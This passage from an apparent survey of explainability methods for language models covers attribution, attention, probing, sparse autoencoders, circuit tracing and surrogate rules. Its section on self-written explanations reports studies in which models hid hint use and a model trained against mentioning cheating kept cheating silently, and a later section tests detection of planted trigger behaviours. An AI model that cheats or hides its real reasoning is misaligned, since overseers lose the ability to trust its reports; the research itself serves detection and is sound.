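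Ali and colleagues also looked for gender bias in a DistilBERT sentiment model by collecting the relevance scores of every name in SST-2. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed the model most towards a positive label included "lee", "barry" and "coen", and those that pushed it most towards a negative one included "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro". Some of this may reflect the subject matter, since "coen" in a film review probably refers to the directors. But the analysis shows that users can combine local scores to look for patterns across a dataset, which weakens Binder and colleagues' argument that local methods are impractical for auditing.

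*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a context-aware, layer-wise version of integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights resemble attribution scores because they are the proportions in which a model mixes its tokens, but a program has to average or combine them to obtain one score per word. The smaller BERT, for example, has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. For the five tokens of "The fish was good!", each head produces a table of 25 weights, which makes 3,600 in total.

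Jain and Wallace questioned this use of attention in 2019, in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions. The attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For many texts, they also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged when the rest of the trained network was kept fixed. They argued that the original weights do not explain a label if attention to quite different words would have led to the same one.

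Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the alternative weights were artificial, because a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, and no trained network had produced the alternatives. They therefore trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention, which was harder than altering the weights text by text. They also transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network performed better with the original weights than with equal weights or with weights from the networks trained to differ, so the original weights contained useful information about the words. On some datasets, though, equal weights worked as well as learned ones in the original network, so attention could not explain much in those cases.

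The two papers also differ on what an explanation is. Jain and Wallace expect it to exclude alternatives, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that one prediction may have several explanations, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

Neither paper settles the question for BERT, where attention is harder to interpret. After the first layer, the embedding of "good" also contains information from the other tokens, so a large weight on that embedding isn't necessarily a large weight on the word itself. In Ali and colleagues' tests, ranking words by attention weights alone was only a little better than ordering them at random. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a label. This is good evidence against using them as word scores, at least in classifiers like BERT. They are still relevant because they are part of the computation and work considerably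 better when combined with gradients.

Binder and colleagues misleadingly group Ali and colleagues' method with approaches based on attention weights. The method uses the weights as fixed proportions for passing relevance back, and Ali and colleagues present attention-only scores as weaker alternatives.

### Symbolic XAI

Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, address the problem that word scores hide interactions. They assign relevance to logical formulas, in which ∧ means "and" and ¬ means that a word is absent. Their method first divides a prediction into one term for each set of words. With the invented scores for "not good", the terms are:

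- "not" alone: −1
- "good" alone: +3
- both together: −2 − (−1) − 3 = −4

The relevance of a formula is the sum of the terms for which it is true. "Not ∧ good" has a relevance of −4, and "good ∧ ¬not" has a relevance of +3. Dividing the joint term equally between the two words gives the Shapley values again: −1 − 2 = −3 for "not" and 3 − 2 = +1 for "good". The other imaginary model had the same Shapley values, but its relevance for "not ∧ good" is zero, so the formulas distinguish two models that have identical word scores.

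A program can calculate the terms by removing words, as here, or by using relevance propagation. The number of terms doubles with each extra word, so Schnake and colleagues use only sets of up to four words. For a 20-word sentence, this limit reduces the number of non-empty sets from 1,048,575 to 6,195, but it excludes interactions among five or more words.

Users can choose a formula themselves or let a program search for the one that correlates best with the terms. Schnake and colleagues ran this search for a BERT sentiment model on 36 sentences in which "but" joins two halves with opposite opinions. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so.", the best formula was "¬(strange it is) ∧ delightfully". Most of the other formulas also combined words from the second half with the absence of words from the first, which suggested that the model relies mainly on what follows "but". On 410 sentences,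 using only the second half reduced accuracy from 84.63 to 84.39 percent, a difference of one sentence. The small loss is less surprising because the selected sentences all had a second half with the same sentiment as the whole.

Schnake and colleagues also compared their method with relevance propagation and simple word removal, in tests that took words out of a text or added them one at a time. Their method did better on every measure, but it had the advantage of choosing each word by estimating the model's output after the next change, which is what the tests measure. The other methods ranked all the words once at the start.

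The method originated at BIFOLD, a Berlin institute, whose article *Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models* contrasts it with if-then rules that only imitate a network. According to the article, the method's formulas match how the model actually makes decisions. This overstates the difference, because the search also selects an approximation, and fidelity to the terms depends on how the program calculated those terms.

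Even so, Symbolic XAI doesn't fall clearly into category B or C. Its formulas have conditions, as rules do, but each formula gets a score for a single prediction, as each word does in an attribution. The formulas don't predict the label of a new sentence. The finding about "but" comes closest to a general rule, though Schnake and colleagues had to compare many sentences and run a separate test to reach it.

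### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

The visualisations in category C show what happens inside the model. *Visualizing Transformers for NLP* (Brasoveanu and Andonie, 2020), an earlier survey than the one Binder and colleagues cite, describes tools for exploring individual neurons as well as attention maps. For one sentence, such a tool can display a grid of cells coloured by activation. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, so the full display for the five tokens of "The fish was good!" would have 184,320 cells.

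Finding the neurons that matter is therefore a separate research problem. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2022) surveys methods for finding out what neurons respond to, and applications such as controlling a model through its neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a brightly coloured cell in a visualisation may not have a single meaning.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding x as a sum of learned directions dₖ, called features:

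x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The number fₖ shows how active feature k is, and b is a constant vector. There are usually many more features than numbers in the embedding, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active for any token. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus this penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fₖ|

Here x̂ is the reconstructed embedding, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then label a feature by reading texts that activate it, whereas in probing they start with the labels. For "good", the output might be a short list such as "praise" and "food quality", each with an activation.

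Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in 2024, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers artificially raised the feature's activation, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore influences the model's output, which a successful probe alone would not establish.

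Later work has been more sceptical. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. It found no consistent advantage for the features, even in conditions where they should help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. Also in 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data and model, changing only the random starting values. In one large test, the autoencoders shared only about 30 percent of their features. A list of features is therefore one possible description of what a model represents, and another training run may produce a different one. Researchers can also write rules that describe when a feature is active, which brings this work close to rule extraction.

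### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how they lead to an output. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing this in *Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers trained a network related to a sparse autoencoder to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers from sparse features. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The result is a graph connecting the input tokens to the output, and a program removes its weak connections.

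Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" led to features for "Texas", which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". To test this, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". An attribution over the words of the prompt could not have shown the intermediate step, because the prompt does not mention Texas.

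The calculation treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, as Ali and colleagues' method does. The graph can therefore show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. The best substitute network predicted the same next token as the original model in only about half of cases, so each graph includes error terms for what the features fail to capture. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

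### Explanations that models write

Users of current language models are more likely to read an explanation that the model wrote itself than to see a graph or a word score. Palikhe and colleagues distinguish chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write intermediate steps, from self-explanation, which adds a justification to the answer. Asked about "The fish was good!", a model might reply that the review is positive because the customer praises the fish. Asking for an explanation needs no access to embeddings and works with closed models, but the reply is itself predicted text and is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the label.

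Circuit tracing has revealed a mismatch between a model's account of how it reached an answer and the computation it used. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method that schools teach, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The circuit-tracing graph showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined the last digit.

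In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this problem in models that reason at length before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

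The result applies best to influences that a model can easily use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found later in 2025 that when a hint required complicated working out, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model was using it. Training can still make such reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Stated reasoning is therefore useful for noticing a problem, but the absence of a factor from that reasoning is weak evidence that the factor played no part.

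### Does "other" still name a family?

Four of the five works that Binder and colleagues placed in category C score words or pairs of words for one prediction. Only the visualisations of neurons do something else. In 2022, the category could have been called "attribution" with one exception, but the techniques it would have to hold now are much more varied:

| Technique | Output for one sentence | Access needed |
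|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | a positive or negative score per word | inputs and outputs |
| Relevance propagation | a positive or negative score per token | inside of the model |
| Attention weights | tables of weights between tokens | inside of the model |
| Symbolic XAI | formulas about words, with scores | inputs and outputs, or the inside |
| Sparse autoencoders | labelled features active for each token | inside of the model |
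| Circuit tracing | a graph from words through features to an output | inside of the model |
| Stated reasoning | ordinary text | the model's reply |

The category has also become disproportionately large. Palikhe and colleagues list 24 methods in their overview. Six are forms of probing and would belong in or near category A, and none extracts rules. The remaining 18 would count as "other". These include Szczepański and colleagues' work on fake news, which Binder and colleagues put in category B for its anchors, but Palikhe and colleagues describe only its use of LIME. The list is a selection, so the exact share means little.

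Attribution methods form a family, although the "other" category as a whole no longer does. These methods produce the same kind of output, so researchers can compare them with the same tests, as Ali and colleagues did. The later additions are closer to methods in other categories. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, like probes, to investigate what embeddings contain. Circuit tracing resembles decompositional rule extraction because it follows a chain of units through the layers, but it covers one prompt at a time and does not produce rules. Stated reasoning makes a model comprehensible in Doran and colleagues' sense, although the model remains opaque.

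## Whether probes and surrogate rules explain predictions

Neither an accurate probe nor a high-fidelity surrogate shows how a model reaches its predictions. The model may never use the property the probe finds, and it may not follow the surrogate's rules.

Combining probes with surrogate rules still doesn't show how a model reached its prediction. In "The fish was good!", a probe might correctly identify "good" as an adjective, and a rule might correctly predict the sentence's label from its grammar, even if BERT relied only on the word itself. This is why Binder and colleagues write only of "reconstructing" BERT.

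### Control tasks

Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe learns as well as on the embeddings. A large probe could memorise that "fish" is a noun and "good" is an adjective. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much memorising a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Fish" might always count as an adverb, for example. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels, which it could learn only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two results selectivity:

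selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They also probed for dependencies by predicting which word each word depends on. In the random version, each word in the vocabulary always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent. The bilinear probe extends the linear probe to pairs of words, and the other two are small networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer.

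| Probe | Part of speech, real | Part of speech, random | Selectivity | Dependencies, real | Dependencies, random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For part of speech, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the added capacity mostly helped the probe memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help probes with hidden layers.

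Selectivity can also change a conclusion about where a model represents a property. Linear probes for part of speech reached 97.2 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 percent on its second and 96.3 percent on an untrained layer. The second layer's accuracy is hardly better than the untrained layer's, but its selectivity is the highest of the three, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer and uses this to predict their part of speech. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that the lower layers represent parts of speech best.

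*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control works as intended. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its result on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, and Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this criticism. The same linear probe reached about 71 percent on random labels with ELMo's first layer and 65 percent with its second, so the embeddings also affect the score.

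Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, presents it as a baseline for probes.

### Description length

Selectivity requires a researcher to look for a probe of the right size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this search by measuring how much effort it takes to predict the labels well. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending a label to which a probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits.

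Bob also needs the probe, and sending its parameters would cost bits too. In the version that is easier to program, Alice and Bob avoid this cost by training identical probes as they go:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without using a probe.
2. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next portion in fewer bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

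The total length of the code is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | embedding)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later labels. The Penn Treebank training data contain 950,028 words with 45 possible labels, so encoding the first portion takes about 950 × 5.49, or 5,200 bits. If the embeddings make parts of speech easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate after a few portions and the rest of the code is short.

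The next table gives Voita and Titov's results for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending all the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Embeddings | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
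| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech, but the random labels needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. The real labels had a shorter code in all ten, even though accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight.

A second version of the method also sends the probe's parameters and removes units that don't shorten the total message. For layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers with real labels, and 272 and 260 with random ones.

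The method also distinguishes better between trained and untrained models. On dependency labels, probes reached 94.0 percent with ELMo's first layer and 90.3 percent with a copy that had random weights. The difference in code length was much larger, with the untrained copy needing a code 43 percent longer. Voita and Titov report that both versions of their method agree, but in their results for coreference in the second layer, the version that sends the parameters gives the untrained copy a slightly shorter code than the trained model.

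### The information in the original sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be small. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much an embedding R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding R is known. A word that is equally likely to be a noun or a verb has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If a small probe reduces this to 0.4 bits, the embedding contains at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. If a larger probe reduces it to 0.1 bits, the embedding contains at least 0.9 bits. The larger probe gives the better estimate, so by this definition researchers should always use the best probe they can build, regardless of whether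 it "just learned the task".

Under the same definition, BERT's embeddings can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, because BERT calculates them from the sentence. BERT also almost certainly gives different sentences different embeddings, so no information is lost, and the embeddings contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original text. If probing only tests whether this information is present, we know the answer in advance and learn nothing about BERT.

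Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with context-free word vectors in 11 languages. They estimated that BERT's embeddings contained more information about part of speech than the vectors in only five languages. BERT's embeddings cannot contain less of this information than the vectors, so the other six results reflect the limits of the probes. For dependency labels, the estimates were higher for BERT in every language they analysed, but by no more than 12 percent. They conclude that part of speech is not a very informative property to probe for, because most words are not very ambiguous.

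Probing can survive this objection if researchers ask how easy information is to extract rather than whether it is present. A sentence contains its parse tree just as a multiplication problem contains its answer, but finding either takes computation. A layer of BERT can do only a limited amount of computation, so information that is easy to extract from an embedding is more likely to be useful to the next layer. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction, and code length is one candidate. Voita and Titov accept that mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, but add that good embeddings also allow a simple probe.

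This is a sound defence of probing as a way to describe embeddings, but the next layer may not use information that would be useful to it.

### Removing or changing information

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the embeddings. If BERT needs parts of speech to predict masked words, its predictions should get worse without them.

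A common method for this is iterative nullspace projection, which Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, describe in a review of the field. A researcher trains a linear probe and then removes the part of each embedding that the probe uses. For a probe with two possible labels and a weight vector θ, the new embedding is:

h′ = h − (θᵀh / θᵀθ) θ

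If θ = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then θᵀh is 4 and θᵀθ is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's score for h′ is 1 − 1 = 0. The score is also 0 for every other word's new embedding, so the probe can no longer distinguish the words. Another probe may still predict the same property using a different direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure until linear probes do no better than guessing.

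Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could extract a property from BERT and how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions. An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the property, and this finding means that probe accuracy is not even a rough guide to which properties a model uses most.

The removal procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may use information that remains in a more complicated form. Unchanged predictions therefore do not prove that the model ignores the property. Removing many directions can also damage unrelated information, which could make predictions worse even if the model does not use the property. A researcher needs to check that removing the same number of random directions does less harm.

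Changing a property gives clearer evidence than removing it, because the researcher can predict the result. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) takes this approach and describes amnesic methods as limited to removing information. Rocchetti and Ferrara give the example "The cat that chased the dog ___ sleeping", where the model should prefer "is" to "are". The researcher moves the embedding of "cat" from the singular side of the relevant direction to the plural side. If the model now prefers "are", it was using grammatical number to choose the verb, since general damage to the embedding is unlikely to produce exactly this change.

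Newer work applies the same logic to larger models. Anthropic, for example, replaced Texas features with California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines probes with patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. The probes predict which states from the model's chain of thought will make a patch succeed. Patches using states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

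To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The labels in this study come from interventions rather than linguists' annotations, so an accurate probe detects something connected with an effect on the model's output. But the direction the probe uses may only be correlated with the cause of that effect. To find out, the researchers would have to change that direction alone.

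### Rudin's objection to surrogates

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that a surrogate cannot perfectly explain a complex model, because a surrogate that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. If the surrogate agrees in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the rest, so a user can't trust the explanation of any particular case.

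Rudin adds that a surrogate may use different features from the model even when their outputs are almost identical. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, in a way that ProPublica's model could not represent.

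She recommends using a readable model from the start. She notes that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data have meaningful features, such as age or the number of previous convictions. The tokens of a review are not features of this kind, so her evidence applies less well to language models. Her objection to surrogates still applies, especially to Binder and colleagues' rules, whose agreement with BERT, measured by F1, is far below 90 percent.

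Auditors can reply that they often don't need to know how a model works. A bank's auditor may only want to know which applicants the model rejects. The auditor can learn this from a rule that matches the model on every application the bank could receive, whatever happens inside the network. Auditors who argue this accept Rudin's point about features but dispute that it always matters.

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) similarly count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of new inputs, including unfamiliar kinds. They admit that even a perfect match in testing would not prove that the model uses the stated rule. A model that seems to check for the word "lizard" could be checking for either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", an invented word that no test included.

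Their experiments show how much the results depend on the choice of inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify strings of five words according to simple rules, such as whether the string starts with "bush". On ordinary strings, the model followed ten of the rules without error in the test. They then altered the strings in various ways, such as replacing "bush" with "shrub", and trained the model on every kind of alteration except one. The table shows how many of the ten rules the model followed with more than 90 percent accuracy on the kind left out of training.

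| Alteration left out of training | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| Instructions inserted into the text | 10 of 10 |
| Extra spaces | 6 of 10 |
| Markdown formatting | 3 of 10 |

An auditor who tested only ordinary strings would have reported perfect fidelity for all ten rules. The auditing reply therefore works only if the auditor specifies the relevant inputs and tests them. Binder and colleagues tested their rules on reviews from the same sources as those used to generate the rules, so their fidelity figures apply to similar reviews and not to text written to mislead the model.

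Asking the model for its rule would not have helped. After training on altered strings as well, the fine-tuned GPT-3 followed all ten rules with more than 90 percent accuracy, but it failed to state the rule in any of the 200 tests. GPT-4 succeeded in 72 percent of cases in a different test that included examples in the prompt. Sherburn and colleagues did most of this work by June 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

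### Anchors and LIME on simple models

When two methods explain a BERT prediction differently, we can't check whether either is right, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Lopardo and Garreau avoided this problem by applying Anchors and LIME to classifiers simple enough for the correct explanation to be known.

One classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives each a positive weight, with the largest for "good". Anchors returns only "good", because that word is enough for a positive label. The anchor is correct, but a user who sees only the anchor can't tell this classifier from one that checks only for "good", because Anchors returns the same result for both.

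In another case the anchor is wrong. The classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and the review is "Food is very very very very good!" Adding a fifth "very" removes "very" from the anchor. A user would then expect "Food is good!" to be positive, but the classifier labels it negative.

The cause is the way in which the software tests an anchor. It blanks out each word outside the anchor with a probability of one half and treats every occurrence separately. If the anchor is only "good", the label stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives:

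- with four occurrences, the probability is 1 − (½)⁴ = 0.9375
- with five occurrences, it is 1 − (½)⁵ ≈ 0.969

An anchor needs a precision of 0.95, and "good" passes that threshold with the fifth "very". LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so repeating "very" doesn't have this effect.

Lopardo and Garreau also compared the methods on logistic regression, where each word's contribution to the prediction is known exactly. They compared the words in the anchor, and the same number of top words from LIME, with an equally long list of the truly most important words. They scored each explanation by dividing the number of words it shared with the true list by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined, so a perfect match scores 1.

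| Method | Restaurant reviews | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

This comparison favours LIME, which is designed to estimate the weight of each word, whereas Anchors looks for a short set of words that guarantees the label. Some of the difference in results therefore comes from their different aims. The repeated "very" is a clearer failure, because there the anchor does not achieve the method's own aim.

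### Rules for planted behaviour

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, by Francesco Sovrano, extends tests with a known answer to global rules and larger models. Sovrano planted behaviours in three GPT models and two Llama models, then checked whether rule extraction could find what triggered them.

Each model wrote explanations of between 4,179 and 10,544 topics related to climate, health and gender equality. It had first rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or interdisciplinary the topic is. The extraction methods used these ratings as features to build their conditions. The outputs were scores for each explanation, including its length, readability and subjectivity.

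Sovrano planted the behaviour with a program that added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a condition. There were three sets of instructions:

- In the simplest set, the model wrote a single sentence if the topic's rating for commonness was 4 or lower, and several paragraphs otherwise.
- In the next set, it wrote several paragraphs if commonness was at most 2 and positivity at least 3. If positivity was 4 or 5, it also described the topic in a negative, subjective way.
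- The hardest set kept the second set's instructions and added convoluted language for topics with an interdisciplinarity rating of 1, 3 or 5, but not 2 or 4.

Sovrano counted each combination of a condition and an affected score as a trigger, which gave 14 triggers per model. A single decision tree recovered none of them exactly. RuleFit, an established method, grows many small trees, turns every path into a rule and uses a regression to discard most of the rules. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP to estimate which ratings matter most. It then favours those ratings when it grows the trees and selects rules.

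The main measure was mean reciprocal rank at 1, the share of triggers for which the highest-ranked rule exactly matches the planted condition. Across the five models, RuleFit scored 0.314 (22 of 70 triggers) and RuleSHAP scored 0.571 (40 of 70). The table breaks these down, with counts calculated from the scores.

| Planted condition | Triggers | Found by RuleFit | Found by RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
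| One property | 15 | 6 (0.40) | 10 (0.67) |
| Two properties together | 25 | 8 (0.32) | 18 (0.72) |
| Set with disconnected values | 30 | 8 (0.27) | 12 (0.40) |

RuleFit's recovery falls at each step. RuleSHAP's is slightly higher for two properties than for one, then drops sharply on the hardest set. Even that last figure may overstate how well RuleSHAP recovers the hardest conditions, because the set also includes the simpler conditions from the second. For GPT-4o, for example, the top rule for length in the hardest set was that the model writes longer explanations of uncommon, positive topics, a rule that involves no disconnected values.

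Sovrano also measured how well the top rule identified the topics that a trigger affected, whether or not its wording was exact. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the median was 0.75 for RuleFit and 0.76 for RuleSHAP. The two methods matched behaviour almost equally well, but RuleSHAP found the true condition nearly twice as often. This is direct evidence for Rudin's claim that surrogates can reproduce a model's outputs about equally well with different conditions. Comparing only the match with behaviour would have given little reason to prefer one method's rules.

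The test is easier than a real audit because every planted condition used properties from the list given to the extraction methods, whereas a real model might respond to a property that nobody thought to include. RuleSHAP also produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor would have to rely on its ranking of them. A separate program checked the conditions and added the instructions, so the trigger was never inside the network. The experiment therefore shows how well the methods recover a rule from behaviour, but not whether they can recover one that a network has learned.

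In a further experiment without planted behaviour, RuleSHAP found a rule for when Llama 3.1 8B writes subjectively. When Sovrano asked the model for an objective tone on the 173 topics the rule covered, the average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15. The rule was useful for deciding where to intervene. But the same request might have reduced subjectivity on any topic, so the drop is not evidence that the model follows the rule.

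### Evidence that would settle the question

The decisive evidence that a model uses a probed property is that changing the property changes the prediction in the way the property implies. For example, a researcher who thinks that BERT uses part of speech to find sentiment terms could shift the embedding of "good" from the adjective side to the noun side. If the researcher is right, BERT should stop labeling "good" as a sentiment term, but it should keep the label after an equally large change in an unrelated direction. The result should also hold for sentences that the researcher didn't use to find the direction. Selectivity and code length are useful earlier, for choosing which properties are worth testing this way.

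Whether a rule explains a model's predictions depends on what is being claimed. If an auditor claims only that the rule describes the model's behaviour, it is enough for the rule's predictions to match the model's, provided that the test covers the relevant inputs and includes sentences on which rival rules disagree. For example, one rule for identifying aspect terms might use grammar, while its rival uses a list of food words. The two rules disagree on "The blicket was good!", because "blicket" is an invented noun that can't be on the list. They also disagree on "We fish every summer", because "fish" is on the list but is a verb in this sentence.

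Testing more sentences makes it more plausible that the model uses the rule but can't rule out another "zyrpluk". To show that the model uses the rule, the researcher would need to find where the model represents the rule's conditions and change them there, which is the same intervention that a probe needs. Planted rules can show whether an extraction method is generally reliable. They would be more convincing if researchers trained them into the network and confirmed by intervention that it had learned the intended condition and not a substitute.

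## Where the scope ends: bag-of-words, general rules and rules from inside the network

Much of what researchers know about extracting rules comes from networks that are not language models. Binder and colleagues leave this work out of their comparison for that reason. They also reject decompositional extraction, because they expect the rules it would produce from a model as deep as BERT to be unreadable. Research from before and after their paper gives reasons to revise both exclusions.

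### Rules for a network that ignores word order

*Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) explains a network that sorts messages from online discussion groups into four subjects: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units and receives 30,346 numbers per message, one for each word in the vocabulary. A word's number is zero if the message doesn't contain it, and otherwise is higher if the word is frequent in that message and rare in the others.

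Their method has four steps:

1. For each message, calculate the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every word's number.
2. Multiply each gradient by the word's number and keep only the sign. The result is 1 if the word raises the score, −1 if it lowers the score and 0 if it is absent.
3. Keep the 1,000 words that are most informative about the class.
4. Use a program called RIPPER to learn if-then-else rules that connect these signs to the network's predictions, one class at a time.

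One of the resulting rules assigns a message to electronics if "circuit" has a sign of 1, and it matches the network on all 32 messages it covers. Another requires "thanks" and "advance" to have a sign of 1 and "people" to be absent, and it matches the network on 12 of 14. Perhaps people often asked for help with electronics and thanked their readers in advance, in which case the network's classifications reflect the writers' habits as well as the subject.

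The rules reached a macro-averaged F-score (the mean of the F1 scores for the four classes) of 0.80 against the network's labels. They rarely assigned a class that the network had not chosen (average precision 0.95), but they missed almost a third of the network's labels (average recall 0.69). The network's own F-score against the true subjects was 0.82.

The 0.80 figure is generous because Sushil and colleagues learned the rules from the same test messages on which they measured fidelity, and reported the best of many runs. The score for a class had a standard deviation of 10 to 18 percentage points between runs. Runs within 1 percent of the best score shared on average only 50 to 79 percent of their rules with the selected set, depending on the class, although they classified 94 to 97 percent of the messages identically.

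Another problem is that the signs refer to the class the network has already predicted. If a message about space mentions a circuit, the word probably lowers the score for space and gets a sign of −1. A sign of 1 for "circuit" is therefore a hint that the network chose electronics. A user also can't check such a condition by reading the message, because the sign depends on the network's gradients.

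### Grouped words and general rules

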